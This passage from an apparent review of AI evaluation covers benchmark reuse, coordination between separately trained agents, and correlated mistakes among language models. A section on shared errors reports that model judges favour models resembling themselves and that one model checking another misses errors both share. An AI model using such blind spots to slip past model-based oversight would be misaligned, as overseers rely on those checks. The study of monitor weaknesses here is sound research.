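Practice and testing are even harder to separate for agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, because laboratories buy the same environments for both. Careful developers check for copied questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes comparing 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for exact matches, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. Such a check can catch copied or reworded tasks, but it isn't meant to stop a developer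 from responding to a popular command-line benchmark by training on command-line work in general. That was the kind of preparation that moved the scores on MMLU.

### Papers, careers and money

Tests also affect which methods survive long enough for anyone to build with them. According to Koch and Peterson, a record benchmark score gradually replaced theoretical novelty as one of the requirements for acceptance at the leading machine learning conferences. The safest way to get such a score is to improve the current best method slightly. A researcher with a very different idea will probably start well behind and have nothing to publish for some time.

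Koch and Peterson estimated publication rates for several families of methods from 1993 to 2018. Papers on deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, surged in 2013, the year after a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet competition with an error rate more than ten percentage points below its rivals'. The number of papers on other methods stayed roughly flat while the field grew quickly, so their share shrank. Koch and Peterson call the result an "epistemic monoculture", meaning that nearly everyone pursues knowledge in the same way, here by building ever larger neural networks.

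Koch and Peterson's own history suggests that benchmarks alone could not have done this. Researchers competed on benchmarks for about 25 years before 2012, and in that time decision trees, Bayesian networks, support vector machines and neural networks each flourished for a period. Then graphics chips and very large datasets became available, and neural networks could exploit them far better than the alternatives could. Large technology companies then had commercial reasons to continue. A principal scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computation was the path of least resistance, because it guaranteed some improvement in scores, whereas intellectual breakthroughs were unpredictable. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a later version of the argument, describes benchmarking and deep learning as reinforcing each other, because benchmarks reward accuracy,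 at which large networks excel, and large networks are so hard to understand that researchers have few other ways to judge them.

In *Position*, an essay presented at a leading machine learning conference, Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) argues that reviewers treat size and complexity as signs of depth, so small experiments that might explain how a method works go unpublished. The essay contains no original measurements, but it identifies a disadvantage for smaller groups, which cannot afford the large experiments needed for a record benchmark score. If these groups drop out or copy the leaders, fewer systems will differ from the leading ones in their design and in how they fail.

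### Does a reused test wear out?

Benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did", according to a summary of Hardt's book from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Statisticians advise researchers to keep test data locked away, because anyone who tries enough models on it will eventually find one that scores well by luck. Machine learning researchers instead put their test sets on the internet and compete for the best scores, which ought to ruin the tests.

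The best evidence that gains on shared image benchmarks carried over to new images comes from Benjamin Recht and colleagues, who built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, another image benchmark, by following the original procedures as closely as they could. Models scored 11–14% lower on the new ImageNet set and 3–15% lower on the new CIFAR-10, but they ranked in much the same order. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) attributes most of the drop to slight differences between the old and new images. The newest models kept their lead, which they should have lost if years of competition had merely fitted models to the old images.

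Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, offer an explanation that bears directly on shared faults. They compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and counted how often both were right or both were wrong about an image. Two models with error rates μ₁ and μ₂ that made their mistakes independently would agree in this sense with probability

μ₁μ₂ + (1 − μ₁)(1 − μ₂)

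which averaged 0.62 over the 2,145 pairs. The actual average was 0.85.

Similar models protect a test because they rise and fall together. Ten unrelated models have ten separate chances of a lucky score, but ten identical models have only one. By the standard calculation, researchers could try about 257,000 models on ImageNet's 50,000 test images and still be 95% sure that every score was within one percentage point of the truth. Taking similarity into account raises that number about fourfold. (Both figures assume that nobody uses earlier results to design the next model, which of course researchers do.)

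The similarity between models that keeps the ranking reliable also means that they miss many of the same images. The average model was wrong about 24% of the time. If two such models are either both right or both wrong on 85% of images, they are both wrong on about 17% of all images, compared with 6% if their mistakes were independent. The benchmark may not be the reason, since ImageNet also supplied the training images and some images are hard for any model.

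Fregonara and colleagues tested a more blatant form of reuse, in which researchers choose a model's training settings using the test itself. Researchers are supposed to choose these settings, such as how fast the model learns, using separate data. The team trained 36,000 models on five image and language benchmarks, trying 30 combinations of settings in each run, and picked the best combination once using the test and once using separate data. Using the test raised scores, but the gain was often small compared with the effect of dividing the data differently. The rankings hardly changed when every model's settings were chosen on the test, though a developer who is the only one to do this gains an unfair advantage. A large laboratory could also try many more than 30 combinations over several years.

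These results seem to conflict with the reshuffled rankings that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found, but ImageNet came with its own training images, so competitors mostly started from the same data. Language model developers choose their own training data, and some prepare their models for the test far more than others. Repeated use of ImageNet seems to have done little to fit models to its particular test images, whereas competition on MMLU and GSM8K coincided with a large change in what models were trained on.

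Models that keep the same ranking on a new test may still share a fault. Recht's team deliberately collected its new images in the same way as the old ones, so the new set probably lacked whatever was missing from the old one.

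## Do agents trained separately in the same environment work well together?

Often they do not. Two agents can train in the same simulator under the same scoring rule, each reach a nearly perfect score with its own training partner, and still fail when paired with each other. A popular test can give rival systems the same skills, as MMLU seems to have done, but cooperating with an unfamiliar partner also depends on choices that the scoring rule doesn't determine, such as which of two equally good signals means "stop".

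In what researchers call zero-shot coordination, agents must cooperate at the first attempt without having trained together or arranged anything beforehand. Researchers usually measure this by comparing scores in self-play and cross-play. Self-play pairs an agent with the partner it trained with, usually a copy of itself, while cross-play pairs agents from separate training runs. If agents do much better in self-play, they are relying on conventions that only their training partners share.

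### Nine levers that pay more and one that pays less

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game for two players who cannot talk. Each chooses one of ten levers, and they get a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1.0 for nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

An agent training by self-play controls both players, so it soon settles on one of the nine better levers and collects 1.0 every time. A second developer's agent also settles on one of the nine, but has no reason to pick the same one. When the two meet, they choose the same lever about one time in nine, for an average payoff of about 0.11. If both had chosen the tenth lever, they would have received 0.9 every time.

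Sharing the environment does not prevent this, because the game's scoring rule gave each developer's agent full marks for an arbitrary choice. More training would not help, because each agent already has the highest possible score. Ordinary self-play will never settle on the 0.9 lever, since that lever scores lower than the others with a cooperative partner.

Hu and colleagues' remedy, called other-play, changes what the agent practises for. Write J(π₁, π₂) for the average score when the two players follow strategies π₁ and π₂. Self-play looks for the pair of strategies that maximizes J(π₁, π₂). Other-play maximizes the average of

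J(π₁, φ(π₂))

where φ is a random relabeling of whatever is interchangeable in the game. Here φ shuffles the nine 1.0 levers. An agent that picks one of them now matches its partner a ninth of the time even in training, while the 0.9 lever has no twin and always pays. In the experiment, agents trained this way chose the 0.9 lever and went on matching when Hu and colleagues paired them with partners from other runs.

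The method requires somebody to know in advance which parts of the environment are interchangeable, and it requires both developers to use it. Independent developers may not meet these requirements. The method also ignores names and labels by design, though Schelling's students relied on them when they chose Grand Central Station.

### Private codes in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They try to play cards of each color in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. They can give each other a limited number of hints, such as "these two cards are blue". Good players read more into a hint than its literal content, so a team needs conventions about what hints mean.

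Hu and colleagues used four methods to train agents on the same game. They trained 12 agents with each method, using three runs of each of four network designs.

| Training method | Score with own partner | Score with separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Standard self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play (shuffled colors) | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play plus practice at predicting which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
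| Both additions | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are almost identical, so a leaderboard based on them would have made the four methods look equally good. The standard agents had developed private codes. In one pair, an agent hinted a certain color to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

Other-play also helped agents play with people. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 points with the best other-play agent and 9.15 with a leading self-play agent. That self-play agent had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point, so a high score with near-copies does not reliably predict how well an agent will play with unfamiliar partners.

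Later methods closed most of the gap between separately trained agents. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) keeps an agent from reading private meanings into its partner's past moves. In three-player Hanabi, other-play agents fell from 23.98 in self-play to 17.36 in cross-play, and the drop was much smaller with off-belief learning. But agents that work well with others trained by the same method can still do badly with outside partners. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, tested a set of off-belief agents that averaged 23.76 with one another. The same agents scored 5.19 with the Will-Hanabi bot, a program that hobbyists wrote to follow human players' conventions. The bot scores 21.05 with a copy of itself, so a lack of skill on its part does not explain the low score.

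Most of this research varies only the random starting point of one team's code, whereas real developers would each write their own. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) built 22 variants of other-play for the cooperative card game Yokai, changing details such as the network design and the learning schedule. They dropped 11 that played badly even with their own partners. Agents from the remaining variants scored an average of 4.89 with agents of the same variant and 4.85 with agents of a different one.

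This is encouraging for developers who agree on a learning method, since differences in their code may not matter much. (One team made all the variants by adjusting a common design, so independently written code might differ more.) But agreeing on a method is explicit coordination, which goes well beyond happening to use the same simulator.

### What Overcooked was measuring

The other standard test is Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a small kitchen and must fetch ingredients, cook soup and deliver it without getting in each other's way. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) found that most failures with new partners occurred because the partner led the agent into situations it had never practised, rather than because the two had incompatible conventions. One of the field's most popular tests of coordination had therefore largely been measuring how well agents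 handle unfamiliar situations.

Their revised version gives the two cooks different information and adds randomness, so that they have to signal to each other. Averaged over the six kitchens for which Chirra and colleagues reprint the results, the older training methods did as follows:

| Training method | Average with own partner | Average with separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 171 | −17 |
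| Self-play with wider coverage of situations | 164 | 12 |
| Other-play | 142 | 15 |
| Varied partners (fictitious co-play) | 58 | 16 |

Wider coverage raised the cross-play score from 36 to 112 in one kitchen but barely helped in some others. Fictitious co-play trains an agent with a pool of partners from different stages of their own training. The gap between its two scores is the smallest in the table, mainly because its agents never learned to do well with anyone. Varied partners can work better in simpler games, but a developer has to train the whole pool first and guess which kinds of partner to include.

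### Varying the kitchen instead of the cook

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) took the opposite approach in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, training agents only with copies of themselves but in a constantly changing environment.

Jha and colleagues began with a small grid on which two agents must move to different green squares. In the fixed version, both squares are equally far away, so self-play agents settle on a private rule such as "red goes up, blue goes down". An agent trained with varied partners may learn to go wherever the other does not, but it fails if the squares move. The researchers moved the squares and the starting positions at random in every round of training and held back the fixed version for testing. In that version, their agents scored 0.931 when paired with partners from other training runs, compared with the 0.955 a perfect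 partner would score.

The Overcooked experiments used a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens, and gave each method 3 billion steps of training. On the five standard kitchens, agents trained in varied kitchens did better with new partners than agents trained with varied partners in those same five kitchens. On 100 new kitchens, the two methods designed to prepare agents for new partners in a single kitchen scored zero.

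Jha and colleagues then had 80 people play with the agents in two of the standard kitchens. The agents trained in varied kitchens delivered more soup than those trained with varied partners, but less than E3T, the best single-kitchen method, which had trained in the test kitchens. People still rated the agents from varied kitchens as better partners than E3T. Those agents bumped into people less often, and people found them more adaptable and less frustrating.

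Gessler and colleagues' diagnosis may partly explain these results. An agent that has practised in many different kitchens will seldom meet an unfamiliar situation, so it may do better with new partners in the original Overcooked without having learned much about conventions. The grid game is better evidence about learning conventions, because its fixed version does have two equally good ones. In either case, a collection of varied tasks leaves less room for habits that work in only one place. Two developers who trained on such a collection would probably build more compatible agents than two who trained on one fixed task.

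### Language models bring labels with them

An agent trained from scratch has no information about Grand Central Station, but language models are trained on a lot of text about it. They might therefore coordinate as people do, by choosing whatever stands out.

In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models 28 multiple-choice questions that researchers had earlier put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They measured agreement as the probability that two randomly chosen players give the same answer, multiplied by the number of options, so random guessing scores about 1. When told only to pick an answer, models matched one another more often than people did. When told to coordinate, models were competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions but did clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where they tended to choose central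 options and missed cultural cues.

Models from the same family agreed with each other more than models in a mixed group did. Longer reasoning did not help, and one model often argued elaborately and then chose the first option on the list, although the researchers had shuffled the lists. Asking for the option most culturally relevant to humans did help, and it brought mixed groups of models up to the human level or above.

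Labels can also mislead. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, used a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. Alice can switch a light on or leave it off for free, or pay 5 points to remove the wall between them. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. If Bob reads the light as Alice intended with probability *p*, signaling is worth

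10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

Removing the wall guarantees 10 − 5 = 5, so the light is the better choice only if Alice is more than 75% sure that Bob shares her code. If they are strangers, she has no reason to be that sure.

Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, wrote in its reasoning that either code would be arbitrary, but still used "on" for cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, treated "on" as the natural signal for dog. Both had the complete rules and the same description of the game. Models did worse when told that their partner was an identical copy. GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall about 75% of the time to about 5%, even though its idea of the natural code was too inconsistent to justify the risk.

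In another of the games, models wrote programs that could coordinate on either a lever with a slightly higher payoff, 1.01, or one marked with a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payoff. Both rules are sensible focal points, but two players who follow different rules get nothing. Alphabetical order is just as fragile because it can change with the language. "Cat" comes before "dog" in English, but *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German.

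Letting agents talk solves some of these problems but creates others. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) gave 32 models small mazes to solve, alone and in pairs. Each member of a pair saw only half the squares, and both had to agree on every move. Nearly all the models did worse with a copy of themselves than alone. In one conversation between two copies of Grok 3, one used (1,2) to mean row 1, column 2, and the other read it as column 1, row 2. The start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), are the same in both systems, so nothing alerted them to the mix-up.

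Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini each did better with a copy of itself than with the other. Across the pairings that Davidson and colleagues analyzed, the odds of a disagreement were 40% lower when both agents were the same model. Results also depended on which model spoke first. When OpenAI's o3 opened a conversation with the weaker GPT-4.1 mini, it set out a coordinate system, and the pair scored 0.77 out of 1. When GPT-4.1 mini opened, o3 partly copied its vaguer style, and the pair scored 0.62.

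Conventions can also form within a group over time. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), language model agents that interacted repeatedly and remembered earlier rounds came to share a convention. Groups sometimes developed a bias toward one convention even though the individual agents had shown no preference when tested alone. A benchmark that tests one model at a time could therefore fail to reveal which convention a group of copies of that model will adopt, and two groups could adopt different ones.

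### Programs that cooperate with strangers

The strongest positive results come from newer models working as coding agents, which write a program, run it, and revise it. Chirra and colleagues gave such agents a description of a cooperative game and up to two hours to write a program that plays it. The agents could test a program only with its own partner, but were instructed to make it work with programs that other agents had written independently. Every run began from scratch with a differently worded prompt.

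On the six revised Overcooked kitchens, GPT-6 Astra's programs averaged 179 with their own partners and 170 with programs from separate runs (cross-play). Claude Fable 5.1's programs averaged 185 and 176. In Yokai, with nine cards and perfect memory, GPT-6 Astra's programs scored 7.3 in cross-play, compared with 4.8 for the best earlier method. Programs by different companies' models also worked together, and GPT-6 Astra paired with Claude Fable 5.1 did best overall. Some programs signaled which convention they would use, detected when a partner departed from it, and switched to another.

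These results do not quite contradict those of Hayler and colleagues, because their coding agents were mostly models one generation older and wrote each program in a single attempt. Greater ability alone has not fixed the cat-and-dog problem. With reasoning effort set to high, Claude Opus 5 removed the wall 74% of the time when playing Alice directly, but the similarly recent GPT-5.6 Sol did so only 11% of the time.

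Chirra and colleagues also changed the instructions while keeping the models, kitchens and software the same. When agents were told to maximize only the score with their own partner, more capable models got higher self-play scores, but the gap between self-play and cross-play widened. More capable models produced more compatible programs when asked for ones that would work with strangers. Capable developers using the same environment can therefore move toward private codes or away from them, depending on what they are trying to maximize.

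### Shared tests, shared text or written rules?

None of these experiments compares developers who share a benchmark with developers who do not, so they cannot directly measure how much sharing one contributes. They do show that sharing a game is not enough to make agents work well together, since the standard Hanabi agents shared one and scored 2.52 together. A test that scores each system alone, or with its own partner, gives developers no reason to remove the habits that cause such failures.

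Shared human text probably explains more of the coding agents' success. Claude Fable 5.1 received no instructions about conventions, but its programs scored 14.87 with the Will-Hanabi bot, nearly three times as much as the off-belief agents, which had learned from the game alone. The models already had a lot of information about how people play, earning 83–89% of the points on a quiz about the bot's conventions. GPT-6 Astra also beat the best traditionally trained agents in nine of ten settings when it wrote its program in one attempt, without practicing in the simulator.

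Memorized solutions are a less likely explanation. No model could reconstruct any of the six Overcooked kitchens exactly, and GPT-6 Astra could not name any of them, although both Claude models named all six. The coding agents also did well in two kitchens that Chirra and colleagues had just invented. In one of them, the coding agents' cross-play scores ranged from 45 to 69, while standard self-play agents scored 90 with their own partners but 31 with others. Shared text is not a sufficient explanation on its own either. GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model from the same company as GPT-6 Astra, has presumably read much of the same material, but its programs averaged 1.80 with the Will-Hanabi bot.

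Written rules had a large effect on compatibility with partners who followed the same rules. These are the scores with the Will-Hanabi bot before and after Chirra and colleagues gave the coding agents a description of its conventions:

| Model that wrote the program | Without the description | With the description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.42 | 18.54 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.38 | 18.21 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12.09 | 19.98 |
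| Claude Fable 5.1 | 14.87 | 20.25 |

The description made little difference with another set of bots, which had learned from records of human games and did not necessarily follow those conventions.

A rule much more general than a list of hints can still help. Hayler and colleagues wrote a short principle telling models to avoid any action that depends on an arbitrary convention. Given this principle, models playing the cat-and-dog game consistently removed the wall and collected their 5 points. The same principle hurt performance in a ten-round version of the game, where partners have time to establish a code. Grok 4.1 Fast had averaged 95.8 points with a copy of itself, but with the principle it took the safe option in every round and scored 50.

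Companies have also published protocols for connecting agents to tools and to each other, including Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent. Davidson and colleagues argue that no protocol can anticipate every situation, and that nobody can force agents controlled by other parties to follow one. A protocol that standardizes only how messages travel would also not specify what they mean, so the two copies of Grok 3 would still have disagreed about where (1,2) was.

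## How similar are the mistakes of separately built language models?

Separately built language models make quite similar mistakes on multiple-choice exams. When two models both get a question wrong, they choose the same wrong answer much more often than they would by guessing randomly, even if different companies built them. The evidence that they make similar mistakes in forecasts is weaker than it looks. In open-ended writing, models often offer the same ideas, but software can easily tell their texts apart. Most measurements of error use models from 2024 or earlier, while some studies of writing include models from 2026.

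### Measuring shared mistakes

Simple agreement, the share of questions that two models both get right or both get wrong, makes accurate models look more alike than they are. Two models that each get 90% of questions right will agree on 82% of them even if their mistakes are independent, because both are usually right. For two models that each get half the questions right, the figure is 50%.

One way around this is to look only at the questions both models get wrong and count how often they choose the same wrong option. Two models guessing at random among the wrong options would agree a third of the time on four-option questions and a ninth of the time on ten-option questions. This measure doesn't show how often two models fail together, since a pair could both fail on just 1% of questions and still agree whenever they do. It is useful because someone comparing two models' answers will notice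 a problem if the wrong answers differ, but will be falsely reassured if they match.

Another approach keeps all the questions but subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The result is 0 if two models agree no more often than independent models with the same accuracies would, and 1 if they always agree. The ImageNet models that Mania and colleagues compared would score about 0.6.

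Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this formula for language models. They count two models as agreeing only if both choose the same option, and they use the probability a model gives to every option instead of just its top choice. Observed agreement is the average, over all questions, of

Σ p₁(o) · p₂(o)

where p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities that the two models give to option o. Chance agreement is

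p̄₁ · p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) / (n − 1)

where p̄ is the average probability that a model gives to the right answer and n is the number of options. Suppose two models are completely sure of every answer and right 70% of the time on four-option questions. Chance agreement is 0.49 + 0.09/3 = 0.52. If they actually agree on 76% of the questions, the score is 0.24/0.48 = 0.5.

The score also depends on the models' confidence, which is a drawback. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 80% on every two-option question, two identical copies of it have observed and chance agreement of 0.68, so they score 0. If the model instead put all its probability on one option each time and was right on 80% of questions, two copies would score 1.

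When a task requires a rating or a probability rather than a choice among options, researchers subtract the correct value from each model's answer and correlate the resulting errors, called residuals, between models. A correlation of 1 means that two models' errors rise and fall together perfectly.

### The same wrong answers on exams

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) ran the largest study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They took models' answers to exam questions from two public leaderboards, one run by Hugging Face and the other by the Stanford team behind HELM. They also had 20 models rate how well resumes fitted job descriptions.

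| Source | Models | Items per model | Result | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 questions | Same wrong answer 42.3% of the time | 12.7% |
| HELM leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 questions | Same wrong answer 60% of the time | 33% |
| Resume ratings | 20 | 1,800 resume and job pairs | Correlation of residuals about 0.65 | No baseline |

Every pair of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard agreed more than chance would predict, and so did 97.5% of the pairs on HELM. Measured as a share of the distance from chance to perfect agreement, the two results are close, at 34% on Hugging Face and 40% on HELM. Agreement on Hugging Face is a higher multiple of chance, at over three times, mostly because its questions tend to have ten options, which makes chance agreement low.

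Some pairs of models made nearly identical mistakes. When two of Meta's Llama models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time, as expected, since one is a version of the other that can also process images. But Google's text-unicorn and a model from a different company, Writer's Palmyra X V3, matched 99.87% of the time. Both were wrong on about 22% of the questions, or roughly 3,100, and gave different wrong answers to only about four of them. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models, but such a close match is hard to explain unless they share some component and so were not built entirely separately.

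The researchers used a regression to find out which pairs of models agree most. A regression estimates how much each characteristic of a pair adds to its agreement while holding the others constant. They expressed accuracy in standard deviations, which measure how widely the models' scores spread.

| Characteristic of the pair | Hugging Face | HELM | Resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two average models from different companies | 0.398 | 0.602 | 0.653 |
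| Same company | +0.066 | +0.022 | +0.021 (not significant) |
| Same base architecture | +0.076 | Not tested | Not tested |
| One model more accurate by one standard deviation | +0.014 or +0.013 | +0.055 or +0.054 | +0.015 or +0.028 |
| Extra when both are | +0.023 | +0.026 | +0.043 |

On HELM, two average models from different companies give the same wrong answer to about 60% of the questions they both miss. If each is one standard deviation more accurate, the figure is about 74%. Coming from the same company adds only two percentage points, so a user with two of the best models gains little protection against shared mistakes by getting them from different companies. Shared origins matter more on the Hugging Face leaderboard, which covers open models that developers often make by modifying an existing one. Compared with a starting figure for models that differ in both company and architecture,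 sharing both adds 14 points, while higher accuracy adds 5.

These estimates are probably less precise than the published margins of error imply. The 349 models form 60,726 pairs, but each model appears in 348 of them, so the pairs are far from independent.

Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy, and the trend held within individual subjects. The trend could partly reflect more capable models' greater confidence, which raises the similarity score, but the team reports consistent trends with alternative measures. The study is not independent of the one by Kim's team, because the 130 models came from the same Hugging Face leaderboard and much of the test material was the same.

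Goel's team also had nine models mark free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. The judges tended to give higher marks to models that had answered the multiple-choice version of the questions as they had, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy (the remaining correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65). For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama 3.1-70B's, although Llama had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, by 51% to 41%. So the similarity extends beyond how models choose from a list of options.

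### Tempting options

The chance figures assume that all wrong options are equally attractive, which is rarely true. Suppose a question asks when the First World War ended and offers 1918, 1919, 1815 and 1066. A student or language model that gets it wrong will almost certainly choose 1919. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to the right one and that accurate models may prefer them.

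If one wrong option attracts 75% of the wrong answers and the other two share the rest equally, two models will agree on 59% of their shared mistakes (0.75² + 0.125² + 0.125²) even if they have nothing else in common. That is almost as high as the agreement rate in the HELM result. Few exams are likely to be so lopsided, but the true baseline is almost certainly above a third. Accurate models may also be better at ruling out implausible options, which would make them agree more without any shared flaw. Goel's formula has the same weakness, because it spreads an independent model's mistakes evenly over the wrong options.

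Errors in the answer key could have a similar effect. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the correct answer count as making the same mistake, and this happens more often with better models.

Neither explanation easily accounts for the effect of a shared company or architecture. A tempting option affects every model, so it should not make two models from one company agree more than two equally accurate models from different companies. Somebody who uses one model to check another will miss the error if both answer 1919, whatever the reason. The reason does matter for determining whether the models share a defect that a better test could have revealed.

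These results also come from older models. The newest models in Kim's resume experiment, including Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o mini, came out in 2024, and all of Goel's models came out before February 2025. If agreement has kept rising with accuracy, today's models would agree even more, but that is an extrapolation.

### Forecasts that share an outcome

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. All the questions had already resolved, between 2019 and 2025. Each model gave a probability of yes, and its error was that probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). A 70% forecast for something that happened therefore had an error of −0.3.

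The errors correlated at 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini, with an average of 0.77. Spiro concludes that the three models are in effect "a single oracle with noise".

The correlation doesn't justify that conclusion, because every model's error contains the same outcome. Whenever an event happens, everyone who gave it less than 100% has a negative error. Whenever it doesn't, everyone who gave it more than 0% has a positive one. Forecasters with nothing in common will therefore seem to err together. If their predictions are unrelated to each other and to the outcome, their errors will have a correlation of

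r = V / (V + S)

where V is the variance of the outcomes and S is the variance of each forecaster's predictions. V is 0.25 if half the questions resolve yes, which gives these results:

| How two unrelated forecasters make their predictions | Correlation of their errors |
|---|---|
| Pick a random number between 40% and 60% | 0.99 |
| Pick a random number between 0% and 100% | 0.75 |
| Flip a coin and answer 0% or 100% | 0.50 |

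Two random number generators could thus score 0.75, almost the same as the three models. Real models do better than random, which reduces the influence of the shared outcome, so some of the 0.77 may well reflect similarity between the models, but how much is unclear from that figure alone. A fairer test would compare the models separately on questions that resolved yes and questions that resolved no, because the outcome is constant within each group and can't affect the correlation.

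For comparison, Spiro cites earlier research in which human forecasters' errors typically correlated at 0.1 to 0.3. But people answering these 568 questions would also have been scored against the same outcomes, so a fair human figure would have to come from the same questions and formula.

Spiro also repeated the analysis without 154 questions that all three models had answered confidently and correctly, in case they had learned the outcomes in training. The average correlation was still 0.78. This check addresses leaked answers, but the errors could still be correlated because they were measured against the same outcomes. On the remaining 414 questions, GPT-4o and Gemini were barely better than a forecaster who always answers 50%, so their errors probably depended mostly on the outcomes.

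All three models overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared fault. But hedging could also explain this, since any forecaster who hedges toward 50% will overestimate yes answers if most questions resolve no.

The resume result in Kim's study has the same problem. Each residual is a model's rating minus a human's, so any quirk in the human rating affects every model's residual. If two models and a person gave unrelated ratings with the same spread, the models' residuals would correlate at 0.5. The actual correlation was 0.65, which is much less impressive against a baseline of 0.5 than it would be against zero. The researchers also rated only 450 of the 1,800 pairs by hand, and they note that such ratings are subjective.

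### Similar answers to open questions

Many requests have no right answer, so researchers have to compare the models' responses with each other. They usually do this with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program calculates from each text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Comparing two lists gives a score, which should be close to 1 for texts with the same meaning and close to 0 for unrelated texts.

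For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models. They analyzed 25 of the models in detail, sampling 50 answers per request from each. The average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Some answers shared whole phrases. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced identical mottos for a self-help page.

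Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two sensible answers to the same request will score high. Pairs of answers to unrelated requests score about 0.11, but that is too easy a comparison, and Jiang and colleagues themselves describe it as only a reference for the scale. Schaeffer's team instead compared answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72.

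The lowest averages that Jiang's team found between different models are at about that level. Under the stricter comparison, the clearest sign of repetition comes from single models answering the same request many times. Even with a setting meant to increase variety, 61.2% of pairs of answers from the same model scored above 0.8, compared with 20–32% of the pairs with different ideas. The evidence for repetition is therefore stronger within a single model than across different models.

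Counting ideas directly can still reveal a large overlap. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. Of 2,150 answers from 43 of the models in Jiang's study, 90.2% did. However, time drew some of the least varied metaphors of the 12 topics Schaeffer's team tried, and people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. Without human answers to the same request, it's unclear whether the models are unusually repetitive or just reflect a common metaphor. Schaeffer's team tried to collect human answers but suspected that language models wrote most of the submissions.

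In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave three creativity tests to 102 people and 22 models. Their main comparison uses seven models from different companies, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3. The table shows the average difference between two participants' answers, where a higher number means more variety.

| Test | Seven models | 102 people |
|---|---|---|
| Think of unusual uses for an object | 0.459 | 0.738 |
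| Write a chain of words, each suggested by the last | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| List ten unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Individually, the models' answers were about as original as people's, but they were much more like each other than people's answers were. The ten-word test is probably the cleanest comparison, because everyone gives the same number of words and style hardly matters. On the object test, telling the models to be as original and bold as possible, and promising them $200 for the highest score, raised their variety only to 0.576. Five Llama models differed from one another almost as much as models from different companies did (0.441 compared with 0.445).

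These similarities aren't mistakes like wrong exam answers. If seven models all suggest using a book as a doorstop, they are all correct. The studies suggest that models draw on a narrower range of ideas than people do, which could make shared oversights more likely, but the studies don't measure oversights.

### Are newer models more alike?

Two studies that include models from 2026 reach different conclusions. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. It sorted the models into nine periods by release date and measured the distance between answers from different companies' models in the same period. On the object test, the average distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On Jiang's 100 requests, it fell much less, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. The distance fell in all 1,000 repetitions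 of the analysis with different selections of models, though each model answered each request only once.
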